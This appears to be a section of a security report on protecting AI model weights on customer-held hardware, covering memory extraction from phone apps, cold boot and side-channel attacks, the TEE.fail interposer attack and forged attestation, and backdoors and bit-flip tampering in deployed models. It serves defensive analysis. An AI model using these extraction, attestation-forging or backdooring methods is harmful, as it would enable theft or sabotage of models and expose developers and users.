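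Fleshman and Lucas (2026) point out in *Living off the Local Model* that Gemini Nano in Chrome runs entirely on the user's computer. Their attacker has already broken into the computer and uses the model in place, for instance to look for passwords, so they don't need to copy it. The computer's owner can access Chrome's weights.bin file, but the paper doesn't establish that a copy would run outside Chrome. The evidence on copying models from devices is thinner for language models than for small vision models.

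*TZ-LLM* (2025), which presents a system for protecting language models on phones, assumes that unprotected weights will leak because owners can jailbreak their phones, removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what software may do. The owner can then open files that ordinary apps can't.

### Capturing the model after decryption

An attacker who can run an app and inspect its memory can wait for the app to decrypt its model, then copy it from memory. This requires control of the software, but not opening the device or using instruments.

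Sun and colleagues tried to extract protected models from 82 apps, using ordinary analysis tools and a deliberately simple method. They got the machine learning feature to run in 29 of the apps and extracted models from 18 of those. They give the success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. They could not test many of the other apps, some because they required a local phone number or bank account. The rate therefore applies only to apps that the researchers could operate, and a more skilled attacker might have extracted models from some of the 11 where they failed.

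App developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, so the models extracted in those 18 successes appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps. The most widely shared protected model in the researchers' collection, which checked that a live person was in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps.

Extra encryption made little difference. The developers of one loan app had encrypted each model, packed the models together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found the models in memory, because the app had to undo every layer before using them. In most of the successful cases, the developers had not wiped the decrypted model from memory after the app finished with it.

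A thief would have had a clear financial motive. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, and Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $772,000, mostly in salaries. The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked. Five replied, and two said in effect that they had no practical way to protect a model on a phone.

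A server that the customer administers has the same weakness, because an administrator can ordinarily inspect the memory of any program on it. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE). When Sun and colleagues wrote, TEEs were hard to use for this on phones, because 54% of the machine learning apps relied on the graphics processor for speed and TEEs could not easily use it. *TZ-LLM* is an attempt to make TEEs practical for language models on phones.

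### Reading what memory still holds

Working memory loses its contents gradually after the power stops, and more slowly when the chips are cold. In a cold boot attack, an attacker chills the memory of a running machine, restarts the machine with different software and reads what remains. The attacker needs only brief physical access and either a weakness in how the device starts up or memory chips that can be moved to another machine. Neither a login password nor an encrypted drive prevents this, because the attacker never logs in and the memory holds the decrypted data.

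In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) copied models from a Raspberry Pi attached to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in chip for running neural networks. Intel's software supported encrypted models, but the Raspberry Pi had to decrypt a model before passing it to the stick, so the researchers read the Raspberry Pi's memory instead of attacking the stick. They recovered the structure of every model they tried, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. Across six models, the copies lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. The researchers estimated that their attack cost under $10, while comparable side-channel attacks needed equipment costing between $1,000 and $100,000, and an attack by fault injection cost more than that and yielded only the last layer's weights.

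The attack works much better at low temperatures, recovering 99.96% of the data at the coldest setting but only 62% when the memory was 20 degrees warmer. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote didn't help, because the errors kept occurring in the same bits. At the error rates reported in earlier cold boot research, the copied models lost up to 70% in accuracy, but a round of corrective training reduced that drop to under 10% without the original training data.

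A cold boot attack reads memory in bulk, so the number of weights matters much less than in a side-channel attack, and in principle the method extends to language models. At an error rate of 0.04%, a copy of an eight-billion-parameter model would contain 3.2 million wrong weights. Experiments on models that fit in a Raspberry Pi can't show whether such a copy would still produce sensible text. Newer hardware may also make the attack harder. If the memory is stacked in the same package as the processor, the attacker can't move it to another machine and would have to find a flaw in the start-up process.

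Won and colleagues told Intel about the attack in March 2021, and Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves, a form of trusted execution environment (TEE). The researchers noted that cheap host computers don't always have them.

### Working out a model from its emissions

A side-channel attack exploits slight variations in a chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it, which depend on the numbers the chip is processing. The attack doesn't require a readable file or a software flaw.

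A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. The chip can't do a long sum all at once, so it keeps a running total. After step *j*, the total is

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is an input and *w*ⱼ is a weight. When the new total replaces the old one, some of the stored bits flip, and the number of flips affects how much power the chip draws. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can try every plausible value of the weight, predict the flips for each, and compare those predictions with measurements from many runs. The correct value should fit best. The attacker then has the new total and can move on to the next weight.

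Guessing the weights one at a time makes the problem tractable, because a 16-bit weight has only tens of thousands of possible values, whereas guessing a whole layer at once would be infeasible. It also makes the attack slow, because the work grows with the number of weights. The attack can take thousands or millions of recorded runs, so the attacker usually needs sustained physical access.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) began this line of research with *CSI Neural Network*. They attacked microcontrollers (small processors found in appliances) running multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. They recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer, the activation functions (the rules that decide what each neuron passes on) and the weights. According to *TPUXtract*, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), the method did not recover biases, the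 constants a network adds to its sums, and failed to extract weights from the 32-bit microcontroller.

Later attacks on faster chips have tended to recover either a network's structure or some of its weights. Structure is the easier target because different kinds of layer leave different patterns in the signal. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) used a $3 sensor to recover detailed network structure from the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable.

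Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks on small devices, whose internal design Google keeps secret. For each layer of a network in turn, they ran up to 5,530 possible configurations on the same hardware to find the one whose emissions best matched the target's. On 18 computer vision models with 28 to 242 layers, they identified the structural settings with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The errors were small, such as reading a layer of 965 nodes as 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the shallowest model would take three and a half days and the deepest about a month.

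That accuracy depends on assumptions that favor the attacker. All but one of the 18 models had branches, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers fed into each join. The attacker also had to be able to load other models onto the device. The attack recovered the model's structure but no weights, so the attacker would still have to train the model or get the weights by another method. The researchers disclosed their findings to Google, according to a university press release by Shipman.

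### Recovering weights from graphics processors

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the weights can leak as well. The researchers attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones, while the boards ran a standard image recognition network. They assumed the attacker already knew the network's structure, so they filled it with random weights and tried to recover those.

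On the older Jetson Nano, the researchers extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. Recording took ten days, and preparing the recordings took another day or two. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, which would add up to 40 days if run sequentially, but it is easy to divide among machines. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recorded for one day and extracted 316 parameters from the first layer at about five minutes each. Deeper layers on that board were much harder because the chip combines four weights in one operation, so an attacker has to guess all four together unless they can arrange for most of the inputs to be zero.

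Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the computing resources to extract all of the network's millions of parameters, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. That seems fair, since extracting five million weights at five minutes each would take 48 years on one machine but only about two and a half weeks on a thousand.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage. This is sensible advice for a factory that keeps its Jetson boards in a locked cabinet, but for a company that sells cameras containing the boards, it amounts to putting the attack out of scope, because the buyer has physical access. The researchers suggest other defences, including shielding, added noise, processing the weights in a shuffled order, and masking, which mixes random values into the calculation. Shuffling and masking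 are done in software, but masking in particular slows the model down.

More recent work has targeted more advanced hardware but has not extracted a large model. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network running on tensor cores, the specialised units that perform most of the computation when a graphics processor runs a language model. A network applies the same weight to many inputs, so they could observe each weight several times per run and needed fewer recordings. They also recorded a desktop graphics card running a language model and detected leakage from 100 cm away, through glass. They present that part as exploratory, and detecting that emissions depend on the weights is much easier than recovering billions of them.

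On edge devices, a language model's conversations may be an easier target than its weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about extracting the user's prompts and the model's output. Their theft would harm the user more than the developer.

It is less clear how far this applies to data centres. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also attacked Google's Edge TPU, consider reverse engineering and model extraction through physical access infeasible in cloud and data centre environments. Horvath and colleagues, in the Jetson study, thought their method could extend to data-centre processors at greater expense, perhaps with several probes recording different parts of the chip at once. The two views are compatible if the main obstacle in a data centre is getting physical access to the processor. In that case, a customer with the same processor in its own building would already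 have access, and expense would be the only remaining obstacle.

### Copying time and model size

How long it takes to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection. The size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. An eight-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight is 4 GB. Copying it takes 40 seconds at 100 MB per second, roughly the speed of an ordinary hard drive or a gigabit network. A one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight is 1 TB and takes about 2.8 hours at the same speed.

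The table compares these times with the time needed to extract the weights through a side channel, assuming one machine does the analysis at five minutes per weight, the faster of the two rates in the Jetson study. The last column gives only a sense of scale, since the rate would change with the chip, the precision of the weights and the depth of the layer.

| Model | Size | Direct copy at 100 MB/s | Side channel at five minutes per weight |
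|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million weights at 32 bits | 20 MB | 0.2 seconds | 48 years |
| 3.25 billion weights at 4 bits | 1.6 GB | 16 seconds | 31,000 years |
| 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 GB | 40 seconds | 76,000 years |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 9.5 million years |

Extracting one weight through a side channel takes five minutes. In that time, a direct copy moves 30 GB, or 60 billion weights at 4 bits each. At five minutes per weight, a thousand machines would need 76 years to analyse the eight-billion-parameter model. Better methods will reduce that time, and the 2026 work already needs fewer recordings, but side-channel extraction would have to become many millions of times faster to compete with copying a file.

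An attacker can copy a model with billions of parameters by reading its file or capturing the decrypted model from memory, because neither method handles the weights one at a time. The published extractions from phone apps involved much smaller models, but the method does not depend on model size. Cold boot attacks should scale for the same reason, although errors in the recovered data leave some doubt. Structure extraction depends on the number of layers rather than the number of weights, so size alone doesn't rule it out, but Kurian and colleagues tested it only on vision models. Extracting weights through side channels does not work on models this large.

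These times also affect how much access an attacker needs. Someone with a few minutes at an unlocked machine could copy any of the models now on phones. Copying a terabyte takes longer than most visitors could stay unnoticed in a server room, but the server's owner has no such limit. A visitor might instead remove an unencrypted drive, which takes a few minutes regardless of the model's size.

Some defences against network theft don't help when the attacker holds the device. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, sending a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model to a drive attached directly to the machine. A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a trillion-parameter model, but a customer who hosts such a model already has that hardware.

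### Where side channels still matter

A threat model for a large language model on a customer's server should focus mainly on preventing a direct copy. Side channels deserve more attention if the valuable secret is small.

A sensor or an appliance may run a network of a few thousand weights inside a single chip, with no file an attacker can read. At the rates in the Jetson study, an attacker could extract such a network in weeks. Whether anyone would bother depends on what the model does. A competitor might pay for the one in a good medical sensor.

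Sometimes only a small part of a large model is secret. Developers often adapt a published model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones. As Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken*, an attacker who can download the published model needs to extract only the additional weights. An adapter of five million weights would be about the size of the image recognition network on the Jetson boards, so extracting it would take a lot of resources but would no longer be unrealistic.

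Encryption keys are the most important case. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and a 4 GB model contains 125 million times as much data. Side-channel analysis was developed to recover keys, and it worked on the Philips Hue lamps. If a device stores its model encrypted, an attacker who obtains the key through a side channel can decrypt the file and copy it at full speed. The signing keys used for attestation are similarly short. A developer who relies on encryption to protect a large model should therefore find out how well the hardware protects its keys, even if extracting the weights directly through a side channel would take thousands of years.

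## Trusted hardware and the physical attacks its makers exclude

Developers who send encrypted weights to someone else's machine rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation to keep the decrypted weights from the machine's administrator. These protections mainly resist attackers who control the machine's software. Many of these systems depend on Intel or AMD processors, and both companies exclude attacks on the wires between processor and memory from their threat models. In October 2025, researchers showed that such an attack had become cheap.

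### From measurement to decrypted weights

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that these Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) need an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE. The processor creates a protected virtual machine, and the GPU then joins it.

As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by hashing it. The GPU also refuses to run firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

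The hardware then signs the measurements. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the GPU does this. Nvidia burns a private identity key into each chip at the factory and destroys all other copies. After every full reset, the chip generates an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key. Anyone requesting evidence sends a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits, and the chip signs its measurements together with the nonce. An attacker can't reuse an old report because it would contain the wrong nonce.

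Next, a verifier checks the nonce and the signature, traces the certificates back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with a list of reference values. The processor's evidence goes through a similar check against Intel's or AMD's certificates.

If everything matches, the developer's server releases the decryption key to the virtual machine. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted channel. The H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no socket where an attacker could easily attach a probe.

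| Step | What it establishes | Who or what the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Which software the machine loaded | The hardware that computes the hashes |
| Signature | That a genuine chip produced the report in answer to this request | The chipmaker, and the secrecy of the chip's signing key |
| Verification | That the software is on an approved list | The verifier, and whoever approved the software |
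| Key release | That only a machine that passed receives the key | The developer's own server and its rules |
| Decryption | That the weights are readable only inside the TEE | The TEE's isolation and memory encryption |

These steps do not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

### How TEE.fail works

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They put an interposer, a small circuit board that passes signals through and copies them, between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext.

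The encryption is vulnerable because it is deterministic. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees two different ciphertexts. They can't decrypt either, but once they learn what one of them means, they can read every later answer.

The researchers used this to recover signing keys. An elliptic-curve signature depends on a secret number, *k*, which the software uses only once. To save time, the software builds a small table of values and works through *k* a few bits at a time, with each group of bits selecting an entry. An observer who has learned what the entries look like in encrypted form can recognise which one the software selects, and so learn those bits. With all of *k*, the private key *d* follows from simple arithmetic:

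*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. Observing one signing operation was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

This method suits keys much better than weights, because the observer must be able to guess what the memory might contain. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights in about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, far too many to list.

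Intel used deterministic encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB of memory on servers. This meant giving up the stronger encryption and the safeguards against altered and replayed data in SGX, its earlier TEE for personal computers, which protected at most 512 MB.

### Cost, access and affected platforms

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They contrast this with an estimate of about $170,000 that they cite from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). The 2019 attack observed which memory addresses a program used rather than the encrypted values. The paper's threat model already included end users who attack TEEs on their own machines to get proprietary data such as licences.

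TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. The attacker uses that control to place the relevant data on the one memory channel that the interposer can observe, force the processor to fetch it from memory, and synchronise the program with the recording. A server's owner already has both kinds of access, which an outside thief might struggle to get.

The researchers attacked Intel's 5th Generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th Generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms the work extends to. The attack affects SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

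The results were worse for Intel. The researchers attacked a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel uses to vouch for the machine's attestation keys. The extracted key let them sign a report for any software on any processor, whether or not a TEE was running. On AMD, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. That exposes the program's secrets but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestation. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the software managing the virtual machines, but it can't hide the ciphertext from someone connected to the memory bus.

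### How a stolen Intel key defeated Nvidia's attestation

The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as if it came from their own, and used forged Intel evidence for the rest of the machine. They did not have to extract any secret from an Nvidia GPU. They tested the attack on applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX, including a front end for a language model. The applications passed Nvidia's attestation while the workload ran without TEE protection.

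The Nvidia report accurately described the GPU that produced it. But the verifier also needed evidence from the processor to confirm that the GPU was attached to the protected machine, and it could not trust that evidence once the Intel key was stolen.

This makes it easy to extract a developer's released weights, which would otherwise be difficult. A key server that relies on attestation alone would accept the forged report and send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, whose owner could then copy the decrypted model from memory.

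### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory preceded TEE.fail, and Intel describes both in an earlier notice. WireTap, from the same universities as TEE.fail, also used a passive interposer to match repeated ciphertexts, and recovered SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer that interfered with memory addresses so that two of them led to the same memory. This let the researchers read and write inside the area that SGX protects.

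The WireTap attack is the closest published parallel to stealing model weights with a forged attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions confidential, and the network sent them the secret seed that its members share. A server that releases model keys likewise relies on an attestation report to determine which machines receive them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that the attack took under 45 minutes and under $1,000 of equipment.

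Intel says an integrity mode on its 5th Generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Integrity checks detect altered memory, so they would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which use passive interposers that don't alter anything.

### What the chipmakers exclude

Intel responded that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that these physical attacks are out of scope. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel had said that this position dates from a 2021 publication, and that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to assign the attacks a CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

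In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that researchers compromised encrypted data and says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Both companies had stated the exclusion before TEE.fail appeared, which is better than leaving customers to guess. Intel, at least, justifies it by saying that another party is responsible. It tells those who rely on attestation to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

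In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) concedes that the attacks need physical access but replies that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He describes TEEs as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is only partial if customers have to trust the operator's building, since the operator they distrust as an administrator also controls physical access to the chip. Schneier is wrong about the documented scope, because Intel and AMD exclude these attacks, but many customers probably do think they are buying protection against them.

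Nvidia's position is less clear. An August 2025 paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope, without defining either term precisely. Its goals for basic attacks include ensuring that interposers on PCIe (the link to the GPU) and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. By that wording, TEE.fail looks like an attack that Nvidia meant to cover and Intel did not.

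Nvidia can't meet the goal alone, because it relies on the processor maker to encrypt data in the server's main memory. Nvidia's own encryption, on the link to its GPU, changes with every message, and its paper calls encryption that turns identical messages into identical ciphertext "unacceptable". But the processor maker's encryption has that property. A developer who reads only Nvidia's paper could conclude that the whole path is safe from interposers.

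Hopper GPUs that share a protected virtual machine send unencrypted traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them, whereas Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. The lack of encryption matters for models too large for one GPU, although tapping NVLink would require different equipment from tapping a memory slot.

### Do guards solve the problem?

The usual defence of the exclusion, that servers are in guarded buildings, has considerable merit. The Ritual engineer's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It argues that an interposer attack there would be conspicuous because someone would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the results. The relationships between the companies also help. Rezabek (2026) notes that in a conventional cloud, the same company usually owns and manages the hardware,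 or the companies involved are bound by contracts they can enforce in court.

The guards protect only the machines inside the data centre, though, and an attacker may not need any of those. With TEE.fail, they could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and present forged reports from there. A verifier that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would accept those reports. The post's example is Google's virtual machine firmware, which Google publishes. Anyone can run the same binary on a TDX machine in a basement, and the attestation looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

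At the time of the post, Google did not sign a statement tying ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines to its own buildings, though it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure provides a signature that identifies the machine as its own, but the processor's measurement covers Microsoft's intermediate software rather than the customer's system. AWS signs the attestation for its Nitro system itself. The author doesn't count Nitro as a TEE and says it would not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Even people who accept that the buildings are secure disagree about how far developers should trust cloud staff.

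A developer can deal with the basement attacker by keeping a list of processors that it knows are in trusted places and releasing keys only to those. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list. It would work well for a partner's data centre, because the partner knows which machines it has installed.

Checking servers against a list works less well when the machine is on the customer's premises. A listed server in a bank's basement is genuine and in the expected place, but the bank's staff can still open it, and guards don't help if they work for the attacker. If AWS owns and operates the equipment on the site, the customer at least lacks administrative control, so an attacker among its staff would also have to break into the software. A customer that owns and administers the server may need only the interposer.

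### Location checks and new attacks in 2026

Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors. They expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. The response during 2026 has mostly been to check more about the machine before trusting it.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which the Ritual engineer's post describes, would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which cancels the old statements. Any hosting company could use the scheme, but its tools had not shipped when the author wrote the post. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses to verify that a provider controls a given machine. This process is slow and can't show what happens after the witnesses leave.

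Other work ties the GPU more closely to the rest of the machine. A May 2026 draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a single report for Azure machines that covers the processor, the virtual machine and the Nvidia GPUs. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its GPUs in one process. Both should make it harder for an attacker to use a GPU report from another computer. If the attacker has stolen the key that signs the processor's evidence, however, a combined report is reliable only if another key, such as the cloud operator's, also authenticates the GPU's connection to the machine.

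Research on changing the hardware started before TEE.fail. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes giving memory modules their own cryptographic keys, so that the processor and memory can authenticate each other whenever the machine powers up or someone replaces a module. This would protect better against an attacker who alters or replays data than against one who only listens, and the paper acknowledges that the flow of traffic on the bus would remain visible. A remedy for TEE.fail would have to keep identical data from producing identical ciphertext, at a speed and cost acceptable for a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues consider this an open research problem.

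Attackers can also get attestation secrets without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a chain of software attacks on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then used a flaw in access to its fuses to read the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because those keys depend on the seed and the firmware version, someone with the seed could produce a key for a version the machine isn't running, and a verifier might then receive false proof of an update.

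AMD can't exclude this attack as physical, because nobody has to open the server. A developer with Milan machines on its approved list might therefore have to take them off that list, even if the building is secure.

### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple and Google have each built a cloud service for AI requests that is meant to keep users' data private even from the company. Both addressed physical access more directly than the processor makers did.

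Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, on servers with its own chips. The system's stated threat model included sophisticated attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain or get into the data centre. Apple said it photographed components in high resolution before sealing each server, fitted a tamper switch, and inspected the machines again on arrival, while an outside observer monitored the process. Apple also tried to limit what an attacker could gain from one compromised server. Requests pass through a relay run by another company and carry no user identity, so the attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server.

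Apple published its server software for outside researchers to inspect and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. The researchers still have to take the physical inspections largely on trust.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It combines Google's own AI chips with TEEs on AMD processors, and Google listed memory encryption among its protections against physical theft of data. AMD excludes physical attacks on that encryption from its threat model, so the design also depends on the security of Google's data centres. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the system for Google, concluded that it strongly limited the risk from malicious insiders, but that Google acting as a whole organisation could still expose user data.

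Both designs protect the user's requests, but much of that protection doesn't extend to the model's weights. Spreading requests across many servers limits how many an attacker can see by compromising one machine. However, any server that can answer a request alone has to hold the complete model, so an attacker who reads its memory gets all the weights. Apple's sealing and inspection would help protect both requests and weights, but they would be difficult to reproduce in a customer's building, where the inspecting company doesn't control the room.

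### Releasing weights on a renewable lease

Microsoft addressed those buildings in its September 2026 guidance on edge AI. It says that before releasing weights, keys or data, a verifier should check whether it trusts both the platform that will run the workload and the components that the platform will load. Attestation is used to check the platform, and provenance, a record of where and how a component was built, is used to check the components. Microsoft requires both because either the machine or the model can be compromised when the other is not.

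Microsoft also advises treating release as a renewable lease, because a machine can change after it passes the check. The machine has to keep producing fresh evidence, and the lease expires when that evidence no longer matches the approved state. This improves on checking once at installation. For instance, if a chipmaker revokes a stolen attestation key, any machine that depends on it should fail its next renewal.

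Even a one-day lease leaves ample time to copy a large model, and the attacker keeps the copy after the lease expires. An interposer that only reads traffic doesn't change the software measurements, so the machine would still pass attestation. An attacker who can forge attestation reports can keep renewing the lease until someone discovers the theft.

Microsoft recognises that sites without a network connection can't rely on live revocation and need to verify and enforce the rules locally. Nertney warns that an offline check of Nvidia's GPUs may use an outdated local list of revoked certificates. The developer has to choose between a long lease, which leaves a compromised machine running, and a short one, which may stop the model at a hospital or factory whose connection is down.

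Microsoft's guidance limits its claims about protected memory to each platform's documented threat model, and those of Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks. For what attestation doesn't cover, it relies on physical controls, which "address what measurement cannot see", but it doesn't specify them. Locked racks, tamper seals and cameras would make sense against visitors and thieves, but on a customer-owned site the customer holds the keys to the rack and can switch off the cameras. A developer worried about the customer would need its own right to inspect the hardware, or would have to keep its most valuable weights off the site.

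## Altering a model on a deployed device

A customer with physical access to the hardware may want to keep the model running but change what it does, rather than copy it. A burglar might want a face-recognition door lock to accept one extra face, and a driver might want a car to stop checking whether anyone is watching the road.

An attacker can alter a model on a deployed device by changing the stored weights, the software that loads them, the computation while it runs, or the instructions and reference data that the model reads on the device. A check on one of these can pass even if the attacker has changed another.

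### Where an attacker can make the change

The most direct method is to edit or replace the model file. Users will probably notice a crude replacement because it does the original job badly. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes DeepPayload, which adds a backdoor to a compiled model that has already shipped, without training data or retraining. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), DeepPayload inserts a trigger detector and a conditional branch into the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, covers TYPHON, which instead rewrites selected weights and calculates their new values without training. Testing the model on ordinary inputs would not reveal a good backdoor, but comparing the file's hash with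 the developer's would reveal all these changes.

The software around the model determines which file to open, prepares the inputs and acts on the outputs, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to change the weights. In a face-recognition lock, the altered software could feed the model a recorded picture of the owner, or open the door regardless of the model's output. The hash of the weights would still match, so the defender has to check the software too, using something the attacker hasn't changed.

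An attacker can also disturb the hardware while the model is running, without changing the stored weights or software. The disturbance might corrupt a number in memory or make the processor skip an instruction. Restarting the device may remove all trace of it, so someone has to notice the wrong answers as they occur.

Finally, many models depend on local files. A language model may read a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and look up documents stored on the device. A face recogniser on a door lock compares the camera image with a list of enrolled faces. If a burglar adds their own face to that list, the lock will open for them without any change to the model. These files are difficult to protect with a fixed hash because they are supposed to change. The defender needs to set rules for who may change them and keep a record of who does.

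### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Computers often store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, give the value as

*v* = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × 1.*m*

where *s* is the sign bit, *e* is the exponent field read as a whole number, and *m* is the fraction.

A weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has an exponent field of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and changes the weight to 2¹⁵.

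| Bit flipped | Exponent field | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 (14) | 0.5 |
| Last bit of the fraction | 01110 (14) | about 0.5005 |
| Sign | 01110 (14) | −0.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | 11110 (30) | 32,768 |

The last flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, as it would almost any weight between −1 and 1, where trained weights usually lie. A neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights, so one term this large determines almost the whole sum, and the next layer receives a meaningless number.

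An 8-bit integer has no exponent. If the format represents 0.5 as 64 on a scale from −128 to 127, flipping the first bit gives −64, or −0.5. That is a large error for one weight, but the weight stays within its normal range.

### GPUHammer and error correction

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips, which store each bit as a small electrical charge. Opening one row of memory cells very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a discrete Nvidia graphics card. They flipped eight different bits across the four memory banks they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

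They then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They tried each of four flips 50 times per model, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. They reported the worst result. The table shows their results for one flip that hit the first bit of the exponent. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first answer was right. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

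| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The attacker needed eight attempts, on average, to remove more than 99% of the model's accuracy. Two of the other bit flips landed in the fraction bits of floating-point numbers and made almost no difference.

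GPUHammer is a software attack in which the attacker runs ordinary programs on a graphics card shared with the victim, without physically touching the card. The experiment shows how badly changing a bit can damage a model, but it isn't evidence about what physical access makes possible.

Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting code (ECC) as the defence. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to repair any single flipped bit in a small group. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia urged its customers to turn ECC on.

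ECC no longer fully protects against this attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improved the attack to cause about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same group. ECC can detect two flips but can't repair them, and Nvidia's card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which is long enough to exploit the corrupted data. Three flips can go undetected. With ECC on, the researchers gained full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker rewrite the model file directly.

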